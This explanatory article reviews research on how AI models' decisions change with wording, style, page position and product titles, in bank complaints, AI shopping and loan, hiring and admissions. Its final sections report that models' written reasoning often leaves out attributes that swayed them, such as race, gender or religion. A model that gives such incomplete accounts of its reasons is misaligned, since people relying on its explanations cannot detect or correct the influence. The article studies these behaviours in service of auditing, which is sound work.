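The 36 styles are also a language model's stereotypes of how groups write. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used real writing instead. They placed 8,011 existing conversations between people and chatbots before questions about medicine, law, benefits, politics and salaries, then compared the answers by the writers' backgrounds. In some subjects, the answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between groups. Average salary recommendations differed by at most a little over $400. The conversations also varied in topic, so wording may not explain all of these differences.

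Human handlers are not a neutral standard either. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) studied complaints from the same US agency and estimated that using a language model to write a complaint raised the chance of relief, monetary or not, by 6.9 percentage points. The estimate assumes that local internet access and the share of residents who speak another language at home affect relief only through the use of these models.

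In three further experiments, 1,010 people rated how likely they would be to offer compensation. ChatGPT's edits, which were meant to preserve the facts, raised the ratings by 0.17 to 0.32 points on a seven-point scale. The outcomes differ too much from Priest's to show whether people or models are more sensitive to style. But a bank that replaces its complaint handlers with a model is replacing a process in which style already made a difference.

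### How strongly the systems responded to facts

Small gaps between groups would mean little if the text had no effect on the systems' output, so Priest included positive controls, which are edits that should change the output. In 200 complaints, one edit added a documented bank error with a specific loss, and another made the problem the customer's own fault. Priest scored the remedies 0 for no action, 1 for a non-monetary remedy and 2 for money, and measured the difference in scores between the two edited versions.

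For GPT-4o-mini, this difference was 1.58 points, or 49 times its largest group gap. The ratio was 75 for Jev and 387 for GPT-5-mini. Relevant facts therefore affected these systems much more than a style did on average.

The ratios are less informative about individual decisions, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the group gaps. GPT-5-mini had both the highest ratio and the highest disagreement rate. For GPT-4o-mini, the average absolute difference between two style versions of a complaint was 0.147 points, so changing the facts had about 11 times the effect of changing the style. The factual edits were also extreme, so they show that the systems respond to a documented bank error, but not that they reliably distinguish a fairly strong complaint from a fairly weak one.

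### Emotional stories and explicit rules

Models can also resist irrelevant text, at least on average. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) wrote nine cases about grade appeals, loans and emergency triage, each with explicit rules. In one, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rules require 680, so the correct decision is to refuse.

One version of each case included an added emotional story, and another included a neutral passage of similar length. A third version, the positive control, changed a decisive fact, for example by raising the credit score to 700. Eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged each version 20 times.

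The stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.4. The models responded correctly to the changed facts 82% of the time, though in two of the academic cases they did so only about half the time. When the researchers removed the rules against considering personal stories and placed the story among the facts, the shift was 2.4 points, which was still compatible with no effect.

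The emotional and neutral versions still received different decisions in 2.9% of 6,734 matched pairs, with nearly equal numbers in each direction. Chun and Elkins attribute these differences to sampling noise, which is plausible at their temperature of 0.7, but they do not report how often two runs of the same version disagreed. Their main result therefore concerns averages and differs less from Priest's than it first appears to.

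In a pilot with stronger stories, the reported flip rate was 43%, but the average shift was only 0.6 points. The high flip rate is probably due to a pairing error. Approval is the correct decision in three of the nine cases, so randomly pairing correct decisions from unrelated cases would produce a "flip" 44% of the time.

Stories may have had so little effect because a credit score below a stated minimum settles the case, which should leave a wide decision margin. Priest's prompt, by contrast, asked more generally whether the bank had made an error and whether a remedy was warranted. When Chun and Elkins tested three ambiguous cases, the largest shift was 8.2 points, in a case that required a judgement about "substantial progress". The confidence interval ran from −1.5 to 17.9, so this is only weak evidence of an effect.

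Second, Chun and Elkins kept the facts unchanged in structured fields and added a story, whereas Priest rewrote the text that contained the facts. Neither study varied these conditions separately. A direct test would use the same complaints with and without decisive rules, and with the facts either in structured fields or in the customer's own prose.

Other studies give mixed support for the importance of rules. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined moral dilemmas, court cases and other decisions that often lack a decisive rule. Changing the framing while trying to preserve the facts flipped 28.6% of decisions in three small models. Simple paraphrases flipped about 18%, so framing added roughly ten percentage points.

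*FairFund-Bench* (2026) had 14 models divide money between claimants. How a claim explained the need for money affected their decisions several times more than the claimant's demographic group did. Unlike a change of style, a different explanation may be relevant to the decision.

Even without fixed rules, however, the way an appeal is framed may have no clear effect. In the negotiation games of *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), AI agents obtained 19.8% of the available money when they appealed on behalf of one person and 22.0% when they appealed for a group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

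### One plain style for every complaint

If differences in style cause unequal treatment, a bank could remove them before deciding. Priest tested this on 500 held-out complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote all 36 versions of each complaint in plain, polite English with events in chronological order. GPT-4o-mini and Jev then chose remedies again.

On the 0-to-2 scale, GPT-4o-mini's education gap fell by 94%, from 0.031 to 0.002, and its status gap fell by 87%, from 0.024 to 0.003. The gaps in monetary awards shrank less, from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points for education and from 0.80 to 0.42 for status. A smaller rerun was too imprecise to confirm either reduction.

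Standardisation reversed two gaps in Jev. The model had favoured older styles by 0.015 points and college-educated styles by 0.008, but afterwards it favoured younger styles by 0.012 and high-school styles by 0.007. A bank that had tested the rewriting step only with GPT-4o-mini could have introduced a new bias by using that step with Jev.

Rewriting complaints in a standard style did not make individual decisions detectably more stable. For GPT-4o-mini, the average difference between two versions was 0.147 points before standardisation and 0.138 after. For Jev, it was 0.084 before and 0.085 after. Priest suggests this is because a standardising rewrite is just another paraphrase. The output supports this explanation, since complaints rewritten in the same style still differed in wording. Of 55,800 standardised texts, including some in two other standard styles, only 799 exactly duplicated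 another.

Taking a majority vote across all three standard styles only lowered GPT-4o-mini's disagreement about money from 4.1% to 3.6%, at three times the cost. Both approaches preserved at least 96% of the systems' response to the factual edits, but at least one auditor flagged a material factual change in 6.5% of the standardised texts.

Standardisation can work better when the detail that varies can be put into one exact form. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave models equivalent statements such as a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of not succeeding. Writing the probabilities in a single form reduced changes in the recommendation from 34.2% to 6.7%. A bank could extract dates, amounts and alleged errors into fixed fields, so that two versions of a complaint produce the same input. Priest did not test this, and any extraction errors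 would carry over into the decision.

Standardising the complaints made them more formal and less emotional, which also removed information, because distress can indicate that a customer is vulnerable. Some regulators expect firms to recognise vulnerable customers. Priest recommends using the standardised text only for the automated decision and keeping the original for the case record and human reviewers.

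## Page position and product wording in AI shopping

A seller on an online marketplace can try many versions of a product listing and keep the one that sells best, whereas someone who complains to a bank usually sends one version and never learns whether another would have done better. If the buyer is an AI agent (a model that chooses and buys products for a customer), a seller who finds any sensitivity to wording or layout can profit from it.

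### A shop with eight products

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, studied how page position and product wording affect AI shopping agents, using a mock online shop called ACES. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as toothpaste or washing machines, in two rows of four. The agent received a screenshot and an instruction to choose a good product for a typical person, then put one item in the cart.

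In each trial, the software shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings and review counts. It also randomly added "Sponsored" labels, "Overall Pick" labels (a recommendation from the shop) and low-stock warnings. Because the changes were random, a product's quality could not explain why it sold better in one position than in another.

The researchers fitted a standard model of choice to almost 4,000 purchases by each agent. It gives every product a score U, which is the sum of separate contributions from its position, labels, price, rating, number of reviews and general appeal. The probability that the agent chooses product j is then:

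P(j) = e^U(j) / (e^U(1) + e^U(2) + … + e^U(8))

This is the softmax formula, with products in place of tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the first row added 1.224 to a product's score. Since e^1.224 is about 3.4, a product's odds of selling were about 3.4 times as high in the first row as in the second, all else equal. A product with a 10% chance in the second row has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. In the first row, its odds would be 3.4 times that, or 0.378, which is a chance of 27%.

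The table shows how often each agent would choose each position if all eight products were identical, as calculated from the published coefficients. An agent with no position preference would choose each position 12.5% of the time.

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row, column 1 | 11.5% | 37.4% | 13.1% |
| First row, column 2 | 27.0% | 12.4% | 8.1% |
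| First row, column 3 | 23.4% | 12.0% | 20.1% |
| First row, column 4 | 15.4% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Second row, column 1 | 3.4% | 13.1% | 9.3% |
| Second row, column 2 | 7.9% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Second row, column 3 | 6.9% | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| Second row, column 4 | 4.5% | 4.3% | 12.1% |

All three agents preferred the first row, but they favoured different columns. GPT-4.1 chose products in the top left corner far more often than those in any other position, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose them slightly less often than average.

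Besbes and colleagues also expressed these effects as equivalent price increases. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the second row to the first offset a price increase of 113%, though this figure is an extrapolation because the random price changes were rarely that large. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offset an increase of only 17%.

The position effect persisted when the agents received the products as a plain text list, so misread screenshots do not explain it. With the text list, Claude Sonnet 4's odds of choosing the first item were 7.5 times its odds of choosing an identical last item. Order has a similar influence on multiple-choice answers, but in a shop it affects which seller makes the sale.

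### Telling the agent to ignore position

To reduce this effect, the researchers told the agents not to be influenced by a product's position. Claude Sonnet 4's odds ratio for the first row fell from 3.5 to 2.8, GPT-4.1's from 2.9 to 2.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 1.9 to 1.5. The instruction probably helped a little, since the change for Claude Sonnet 4 is more than three times its standard error, although the researchers describe that change as not statistically significant.

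Adding to the prompt that the customer was price-sensitive reduced the position effect more. The ratio fell to about 1.8 for both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash now slightly preferred the second row. Price separated the products more clearly, so fewer choices were close enough for position to make a difference. An operator may therefore reduce position effects more by finding out what the customer wants than by telling the model not to favor a position.

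### Missed bargains

In another test, all eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a rating 0.1 higher, which made it objectively the best choice. An agent choosing at random would miss it 87.5% of the time.

| Agent | Missed a 1% discount | Missed a 10% discount | Missed a rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
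| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In some explanations, the agent treated the listings as identical. In others, it mentioned the lower price but dismissed it as a display error or a temporary discount. Missing a 1% discount on a $20 item costs the customer 20 cents, so these errors matter to shoppers mainly when they recur over many purchases. Later models generally did better. The revised study, which adds agents such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, reports that performance on these simple tasks kept improving, but that strong position effects remain and still differ by model.

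### When the model changes

During the project, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one. The preview version was slightly less likely to choose products in the first row (odds ratio 0.93), but the final version was more likely to (odds ratio 1.8). The products had not changed, but one fitness watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, and the best-selling office lamp and toilet paper were different brands afterwards.

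A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. The researchers repeated the main experiment in late September 2025, about seven weeks after the first run. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 behaved almost as before, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's odds ratio for the first row rose from 1.4 to 1.9.

When an update changes which products a model picks, it affects every customer who relies on that model at once, so a seller's sales can fall overnight. Switching between models from one company may have the same effect. In *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* (Manic, 2026), three Claude models chose from the same 20 products a total of 1,980 times, and each chose a different product most often.

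### What a rewritten title is worth

Besbes and colleagues then tested what a seller could gain by rewording a product title. They picked one product at random from each category and gave GPT-4.1, acting for the seller, a screenshot of the page, the product's features and its competitors' sales. GPT-4.1 rewrote the title without inventing features, and the researchers ran the same 200 trials with the old and the new title.

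A leather desk pad had a long title that began "Leather Desk Pad Protector". A new title began with the pad's size and material and moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" forward. With the new title, the pad's share of purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points with GPT-4.1, but by only 5.3 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The average gain in share over the eight categories was 2.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 for GPT-4.1 and 4.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But in 18 of the 24 combinations of product and model, the product's share did not change significantly. In the other six it rose by between 9 and 24 points, and these six account for about 90% of the total gain. Modest effects could easily have gone undetected, since a product with a 20% share would need a change of about eight points to be distinguishable from chance in 200 trials.

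Suppose 40 sellers, each in a different product category, have their titles rewritten. In every category, agents buy 10,000 items a month at $20 each. If ten sellers gain 16 percentage points of their category's sales and the other 30 gain nothing, the average gain is 4 points, worth $8,000 a month, but no seller receives that amount. Each of the ten sells 1,600 more items a month and takes in an extra $32,000, while their competitors lose the same number of sales.

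A seller who gains nothing can try again. If each new title had an independent one-in-four chance of a large gain, at least one of four attempts would succeed 68% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, because in some categories one product may be so clearly preferred that no title will help. Real sellers also don't usually see how a particular agent divides its purchases among their competitors, information that GPT-4.1 had in the experiment. But they can run a similar test by sending pages to the same commercial models.

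The new titles did not necessarily make the agents choose badly. A title that mentions waterproofing early helps a customer who needs a waterproof desk pad. The experiment's instruction did not specify any such need, so the results cannot show whether the titles informed the agents better or swayed them arbitrarily.

### The price of one sentence

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a single added sentence is worth. They showed models two equivalent products, added a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one, and raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. They took that price increase as the value of the sentence. Each product appeared first equally often to cancel out position effects.

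At equal prices, six of the sentences or framings each won at least 95% of choices. But the price premium a seller could charge and still win half of the choices ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% among them. The strongest would let a seller charge about $121 for $100 headphones. A test that only counts choices at equal prices would miss most of this difference.

Some of these sentences carry information, such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers", which is a reason to trust a product if it is true. But one of the largest values came from comparing two listings with the same fact, one worded as 9 out of 10 buyers keeping the product and the other as 1 out of 10 returning it. This is prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, and a seller can profit from it without lying.

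Most of the sentences did not affect Jev, the model that returned probabilities for bank complaints, but the strongest claims about popularity did.

Position and wording can also influence agents wherever they choose between suppliers. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how agents choose software tools from a list. When two tools had neutral descriptions, OpenAI's models and DeepSeek picked the first in 80% to 97% of trials, while Claude picked it in 21%. With five tools, three of the models always chose the one with the most promotional description, regardless of its position. Claude chose it 47% of the time, more than twice the 20% expected by chance.

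### How people respond to the same products

Position, price and praise also influence human shoppers. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared how 17 models and 30 people chose between pairs of products. In some trials, one product carried a nudge, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen.

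| | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

Most of the agents responded to ratings and prices several times as strongly as people did. Cherep and colleagues call this a bias, but a shopper who usually takes the cheaper or better-rated of two similar products may just be careful. Only the nudge had a statistically significant effect on the human participants, who were not spending their own money and may not have compared the products closely. Some nudges, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", were also good reasons to choose a product.

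A product's position on the page is harder to defend as a reason for choosing it. When the researchers matched products on price and rating, Gemini 2.5 Pro became 47 percentage points less likely to choose the product it saw first, while GPT-5 showed no reliable preference. An arbitrary choice between equally good products doesn't hurt the customer, but the seller whose product is in the wrong position can lose nearly half of the sales.

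The agents also followed stated preferences closely. When told in the instruction that the user did not trust expert recommendations, they almost ignored them. When told that the user valued such recommendations highly, they nearly always chose the recommended product, largely regardless of price and rating. A customer's brief remark can therefore make an agent much easier for a seller to influence.

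### What the mock shop leaves out

ACES covers only one step of shopping, choosing a product from a single page. Its agents could not open product pages, ask the customer questions or use past purchases. Opening product pages could reduce the influence of a product's title, and knowing the customer's preferences could settle many of the close choices.

The experiment also had no repeat purchases. In a real shop, a misleading title may lead to returns and poor reviews. Based on the published coefficients, a 0.1 drop in average rating would cut a product's share of Claude Sonnet 4's purchases from 10% to about 6.4%. This risk gives sellers some reason to be honest, but it does not protect against edits that are true and merely well placed.

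The study left out reasoning models because they were slow, which may have inflated the position effects. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 sessions run with five models against data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people, and their chance of inspecting a product fell less when it was low on the page. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models used little reasoning effort. An operator who lowers that setting to save time or money may therefore make the agent more dependent on page order.

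*AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports another experiment by the same researchers, in which eight models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when the instruction was vague and inspecting product details had an artificial cost.

Shoppers face a more basic problem with current agents, which often fail to meet their needs. In November 2026, the payment company Visa published a test of 22 agents that each made 15 shopping trips for items such as televisions and laptops. The simulated customers had specific needs but revealed only some of them, so the agent had to ask about the rest. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded about 57% of the time, and the best two 82%. Buying a television that won't work with the family's games console is worse for the customer than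 an arbitrary choice between two similar ones, so small changes in layout and wording are probably not the shopper's biggest risk, though Visa did not measure their effects.

### How sellers and platforms can profit

Few people let an agent complete a purchase. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, calls the 2026 holiday season "more dress rehearsal than debut" for AI shopping. About 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites from AI services rose by 91% on Cyber Monday compared with a year earlier, though these were visits rather than purchases by agents. But a chatbot that recommends three products has ruled out many others, so sellers can profit from its sensitivity to page position and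 product wording even when a person makes the purchase.

Shops can also profit, because they control the order of products on the page. In ACES, the "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose a product, which fits the observation in Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) that agents are less susceptible to advertisements made for people. The position that comes with an advertisement can outweigh the label. For Claude Sonnet 4, the label multiplied a product's odds of selection by 0.87 and the first row multiplied them by 3.4, so an advertisement that moved a product up to the first row would still almost triple its odds. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two effects together multiplied the odds by only about 1.08, so the advertisement might not pay for itself.

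Sellers will use a profitable phrase more often once they discover that it works, so an estimate of the number of affected cases based on today's listings will be too low. Typos in patients' messages don't have this problem, because they are equally likely whether or not the model handles them badly. A seller's gains can also disappear as competitors copy the phrase. Buecheler and colleagues cite an experiment with commercial search assistants in which one seller could gain by manipulating page content, but recommendation rates fell for all products as more sellers did so.

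Dishonest sellers can search in the same way. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), nine models made 6,156 simulated shopping trips and bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of them. Claude Opus was the only model that never bought one. A filter for false claims might stop such a listing, but it would let through a truthful title that a seller had picked from a hundred versions because one model happened to choose it most often.

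## An automated search for hidden influences on loan and hiring decisions

Just as a seller can search for a profitable title by trying many versions, an auditor can search for details that sway a model's decisions about people by testing many of them, without knowing in advance which will matter. In the studies of résumés, patients' messages and complaints, researchers chose what to vary, so they could find only influences they already suspected. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated that choice in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. Their program uses one language model to propose attributes that might matter, then tests each on the model that makes the decisions. It reports the attributes that shift decisions in one direction and rarely appear among that model's stated reasons.

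The researchers call such an influence an "unverbalized bias", but they use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, fair or unfair. They tested seven models, all of which now have successors: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). Each model decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans and admit students to a university, and wrote out its reasoning before each decision.

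### From 30 applications to a shortlist

The search has eight steps:

1. The program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each group.
2. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 applications and lists attributes that might sway a biased reader. It does not see the tested model's decisions. For each attribute, it writes one instruction for adding it and one for removing or reversing it.
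3. GPT-4.1-mini follows these instructions to write two versions of each application.
4. GPT-5.2 rates up to 100 pairs per attribute from 1 to 5, with low marks if something else relevant has changed. The attribute stays in the search if at least 75% of the pairs get a 4 or 5.
5. The tested model decides on the unedited applications. GPT-5-mini reads its reasoning, and the program drops any attribute that more than 30% of the responses give as a reason.
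6. The tested model decides on both versions of about 200 applications.
7. GPT-5-mini reads the reasoning for the decisions that flipped, and the program again drops attributes cited in more than 30% of the responses.
8. A statistical test determines whether the program reports the attribute, drops it, or returns to step 6 with about twice as many pairs.

Across the three tasks, o3 proposed 647 attributes. Removing duplicates left 556, and the check in step 4 removed another 235, often because an edit had changed the applicant's qualifications. To vary the prestige of a school, for example, GPT-4.1-mini replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college. If a model then rated the first version higher, the cause might have been the higher degree rather than the school's prestige.

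Later steps removed most of the rest. In the loan test of Claude Sonnet 4, 152 attributes reached step 5. The program dropped 68 because Claude cited them in its decisions on unedited applications and 59 because Claude cited them when a decision flipped. Another 22 had no statistically significant effect, which left three.

### Testing the effect of one sentence about religion

Religion was one of the three. In the paper's example, two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude rejected one, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other, reasoning that good credit outweighed the same debt. Overall, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often (p = 9.15 × 10⁻⁷).

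That p-value comes from McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the decision flipped. If religion had no effect, a flip would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. Let b be the number of flips in one direction and c the number in the other. The test statistic is:

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Subtracting 1 makes a small correction for counts being whole numbers. If there is no real effect, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

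Arcuschin and colleagues do not publish b and c, but their other figures reveal the likely values. They describe the result as covering 2,500 inputs, which is the size of the whole loan dataset, but they also mark it as a test that stopped early. Their confidence interval for the shift, from 0.4 to 7.0 points, is wider than any that 2,500 pairs could produce. It is as wide as the interval for a finding about ethnicity that used 1,490 pairs. With 1,490 pairs, a shift of 3.7 points means that one direction had 55 more flips than the other. The published p-value then implies 121 flips, of which 88 favoured the minority religion and 33 the majority one:

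(|88 − 33| − 1)² / 121 = 54² / 121 ≈ 24.1

If Claude had judged all 2,500 pairs, the same shift and p-value would imply about 350 flips, 222 one way and 129 the other.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. Comparing the two approval rates as if they came from unrelated groups of applicants would give a p-value of about 0.03, which is far too weak for a search through dozens of attributes. The paper calculates its confidence intervals without accounting for the pairing, so a third of them include zero even though the effects passed a strict test. For religion, an interval that accounts for the pairing would run from about 2.3 to 5.1 points.

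Some of the 121 flips are sampling noise. Claude judged each version once, at a temperature of 0.7, and the researchers did not measure how often its decision changed when it judged the same application again. The flip rate of 8.1% (121 / 1,490) is unremarkable by itself. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that one clinical agent changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026).

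But noise should flip about as many decisions one way as the other. If the sentence about religion only helped minority applicants, the 33 opposite flips would all be noise, and so would about 33 of the 88 flips in their favor, leaving about 55 caused by religion. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical agents, also recommends a paired test of direction, because a flip rate alone does not measure a disparity. To find out which applicants were affected, the researchers would have had to run each version several times.

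### Stopping early, and what the search cost

Testing every attribute on every application would use most of the budget on attributes that turn out not to matter. The program therefore checks the results after each stage and can stop a test early if an effect is already clear or is unlikely to be found.

Stopping for success needs a stricter threshold than usual, because every additional check gives chance another opportunity to produce a low p-value. The program uses the O'Brien-Fleming method from clinical trials, which demands much stronger evidence at first and relaxes as data accumulates:

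threshold = 2 × (1 − Φ(z / √t))

Here t is the share of the available pairs used so far, and z is the number of standard deviations needed to pass at the end of the test. Φ gives the probability that a normally distributed value falls below a given number.

In Claude's loan test, 84 attributes remained after step 5. The Bonferroni correction set the final threshold at 0.05 / 84, or about 0.0006 (z ≈ 3.4). After 1,490 of the 2,500 pairs (t ≈ 0.6), the threshold was about 0.000009. The p-value for religion was ten times smaller, so the program could stop there. After the first 200 pairs, an attribute would have passed only if it had flipped about three quarters of the decisions in the same direction.

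The program can stop a test early for futility. After at least 25 flips, it simulates the rest of the test, assuming the effect stays the same size, and drops the attribute if the chance of reaching significance is below 1%. For example, one model accepted 27.5% of résumés that listed the applicant's pronouns and 29.1% of those that did not, and in the simulation this gap had no realistic chance of becoming significant. This rule can miss a real effect that looks small in the first few hundred pairs.

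Early stopping reduced the number of pairs by about 40% and the total cost by about a third, from an estimated $7,500 to $5,043. Most of the money paid for 2.3 million decisions on edited applications. Running the tests on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,487, compared with $31 for Gemma 3 12B. For a new dataset with 1,000 applications and 100 attributes, the researchers estimate that testing six models would cost $150 to $2,000 in total.

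They also give a cost of $97 per finding, based on 52 findings, but many of these are versions of the same influence. For instance, four of Claude's six findings in hiring concern gender. If all findings about the same broad attribute in the same model and task count as one, 31 remain, at about $163 each.

### Familiar and unexpected influences

The table groups the findings by task. The last column shows how much the acceptance rate rose, in percentage points, across the models and the versions of each attribute.

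| Task | Favoured version | Models affected | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female | 5 of 7 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Black | 5 of 7 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Fluent in Spanish | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |
| Loans | Female | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minority | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Flawless English | Both Gemma models, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 |
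| Loans | Formal tone | Both Gemma models | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Female | 3 of 7 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minority | 4 of 7 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority group. This matches what Karvonen and Marks found by hand with the same résumés. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they did not test this.

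Of the 52 findings, 46 concerned gender, race, ethnicity or religion, which most auditors would have tested anyway. o3 had instructions to pay special attention to protected attributes, which probably contributed to this high share. The other six findings concerned Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing, which nobody had specified in advance.

In the test of whether English proficiency affects loan decisions, GPT-4.1-mini filled one version of an application with grammatical errors and left the other flawless. In one pair, the applicant had a credit score of 584. Gemma 3 12B called that score too low to approve when it read the version with errors, but was "cautiously inclined to approve" the flawless one. Grammar has little to do with whether someone repays a loan, so this influence is hard to defend.

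The evidence on formal writing is less clear. In the published example, an applicant wanted about $74,000 for a vacation. Gemma 3 27B rejected the casual version, which mentioned relaxing and having "some great times", and approved the formal version, which said the trip would allow "my family and me to recharge". Only the formal excerpt mentions family, so the two differ in more than tone.

Spanish fluency helped applicants for an IT job that did not require it. To test whether models valued the language skill or associated it with an ethnic group, the researchers compared four languages in four other models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had effects between −2.5 and 2.0 points. Mandarin raised it by 5.5 points in one model and by at most 2.5 in the others. This pattern fits an ethnic association better than a general preference for people who speak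 several languages. But each comparison used only 200 pairs, and none of the effects passed the corrected significance threshold.

The researchers also tested these three attributes in the other tasks, using one model for each combination. Formal writing had no clear effect in hiring, and Spanish fluency had none in lending. English proficiency raised acceptance in hiring by 21.5 points, a much larger shift than in lending. The program did not report this effect because the model cited English proficiency in 79% of responses. The same model therefore needs separate tests for hiring and lending.

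### Why reading the model's reasoning is not enough

Someone who read the model's explanations instead of running this search could miss these influences. One loan applicant in the study was a janitor with an income of $156,564. When the application described the applicant as Caucasian, Claude called the income suspiciously high for a janitor, mentioned possible fraud and rejected the loan. When it described the applicant as African American, Claude called the same income a "strong income level" and approved the loan. As with the résumés, only comparing the two versions reveals the inconsistency.

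Claude cited ethnicity in 1.7% of its responses in flipped pairs, and religion in 12.4%. As in the résumé study, these low rates do not prove that Claude deliberately concealed the influence. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early experiment in which the order of the answer options influenced GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, but their explanations never mentioned it.

Training a model to reason at length does not seem to eliminate hidden influences. QwQ-32B, which had such training, openly cited 96 of the 99 attributes that significantly affected its loan decisions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a conventional model built on the same base, cited 104 of 107. Each model rarely mentioned the remaining three.

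Reading the models' explanations is useful, since both models cited about 97% of the attributes that affected them. But an attribute counted as cited if it appeared in more than 30% of the responses in flipped pairs, so a reviewer could still miss it in most cases. The attributes the models left out included race and gender, which a lender is most likely to be looking for.

Because of the threshold, the program can also report an influence that the model sometimes mentions. In the published example about Spanish, QwQ cited the applicant's "bilingualism" as a reason to approve, but in only 11.8% of the responses in flipped pairs, so the attribute still counted as unmentioned.

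An attribute that a model openly cites can still be an improper reason for a decision. In university admissions, Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' likely minority status in 67.5% of its responses, often inferring it from a name and treating it as an advantage, although the prompt never mentioned diversity. The program dropped this attribute because the model discussed it openly, and it reported no findings for Grok 4.1 Fast in admissions. In hiring, moving a candidate's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised acceptance by 20 points, but the program dropped that attribute too because the model always gave location as a reason. An auditor should review the dropped attributes as carefully as the reported ones.

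### What the search can miss

The search can find only attributes that o3 proposes after reading 30 applications. Using a second model to propose attributes, or adding a list from experienced loan officers, could widen the search. The program also tests one attribute at a time. A casual tone might count against applicants only when the loan is for a vacation, and an average over all loans could hide that. Two attributes that matter only in combination would not show up at all.

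The test also misses flips that occur about equally in both directions. If the 121 flips had split 61 to 60, the test statistic would have been 0 and the program would have dropped religion, even if that sentence had decided the outcome for dozens of applicants. Priest found this kind of instability in bank complaints, where group averages barely moved. An auditor could detect it by running each unedited application twice and checking whether the edited pairs flip more often than the identical ones.

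Small effects are also easy to miss. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, a fifth of which flip, an effect must be about four to five points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The average reported effect was 3.5 points, so many similar effects may have gone unreported. The reported sizes are probably somewhat too high, because a modest effect is more likely to be detected when chance exaggerates it.

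Repeated runs did not always find the same influences, but no effect reversed direction between runs. In five complete searches of Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions, the program found a gender effect every time, effects of English proficiency and formal tone four times, and an effect of minority ethnicity twice.

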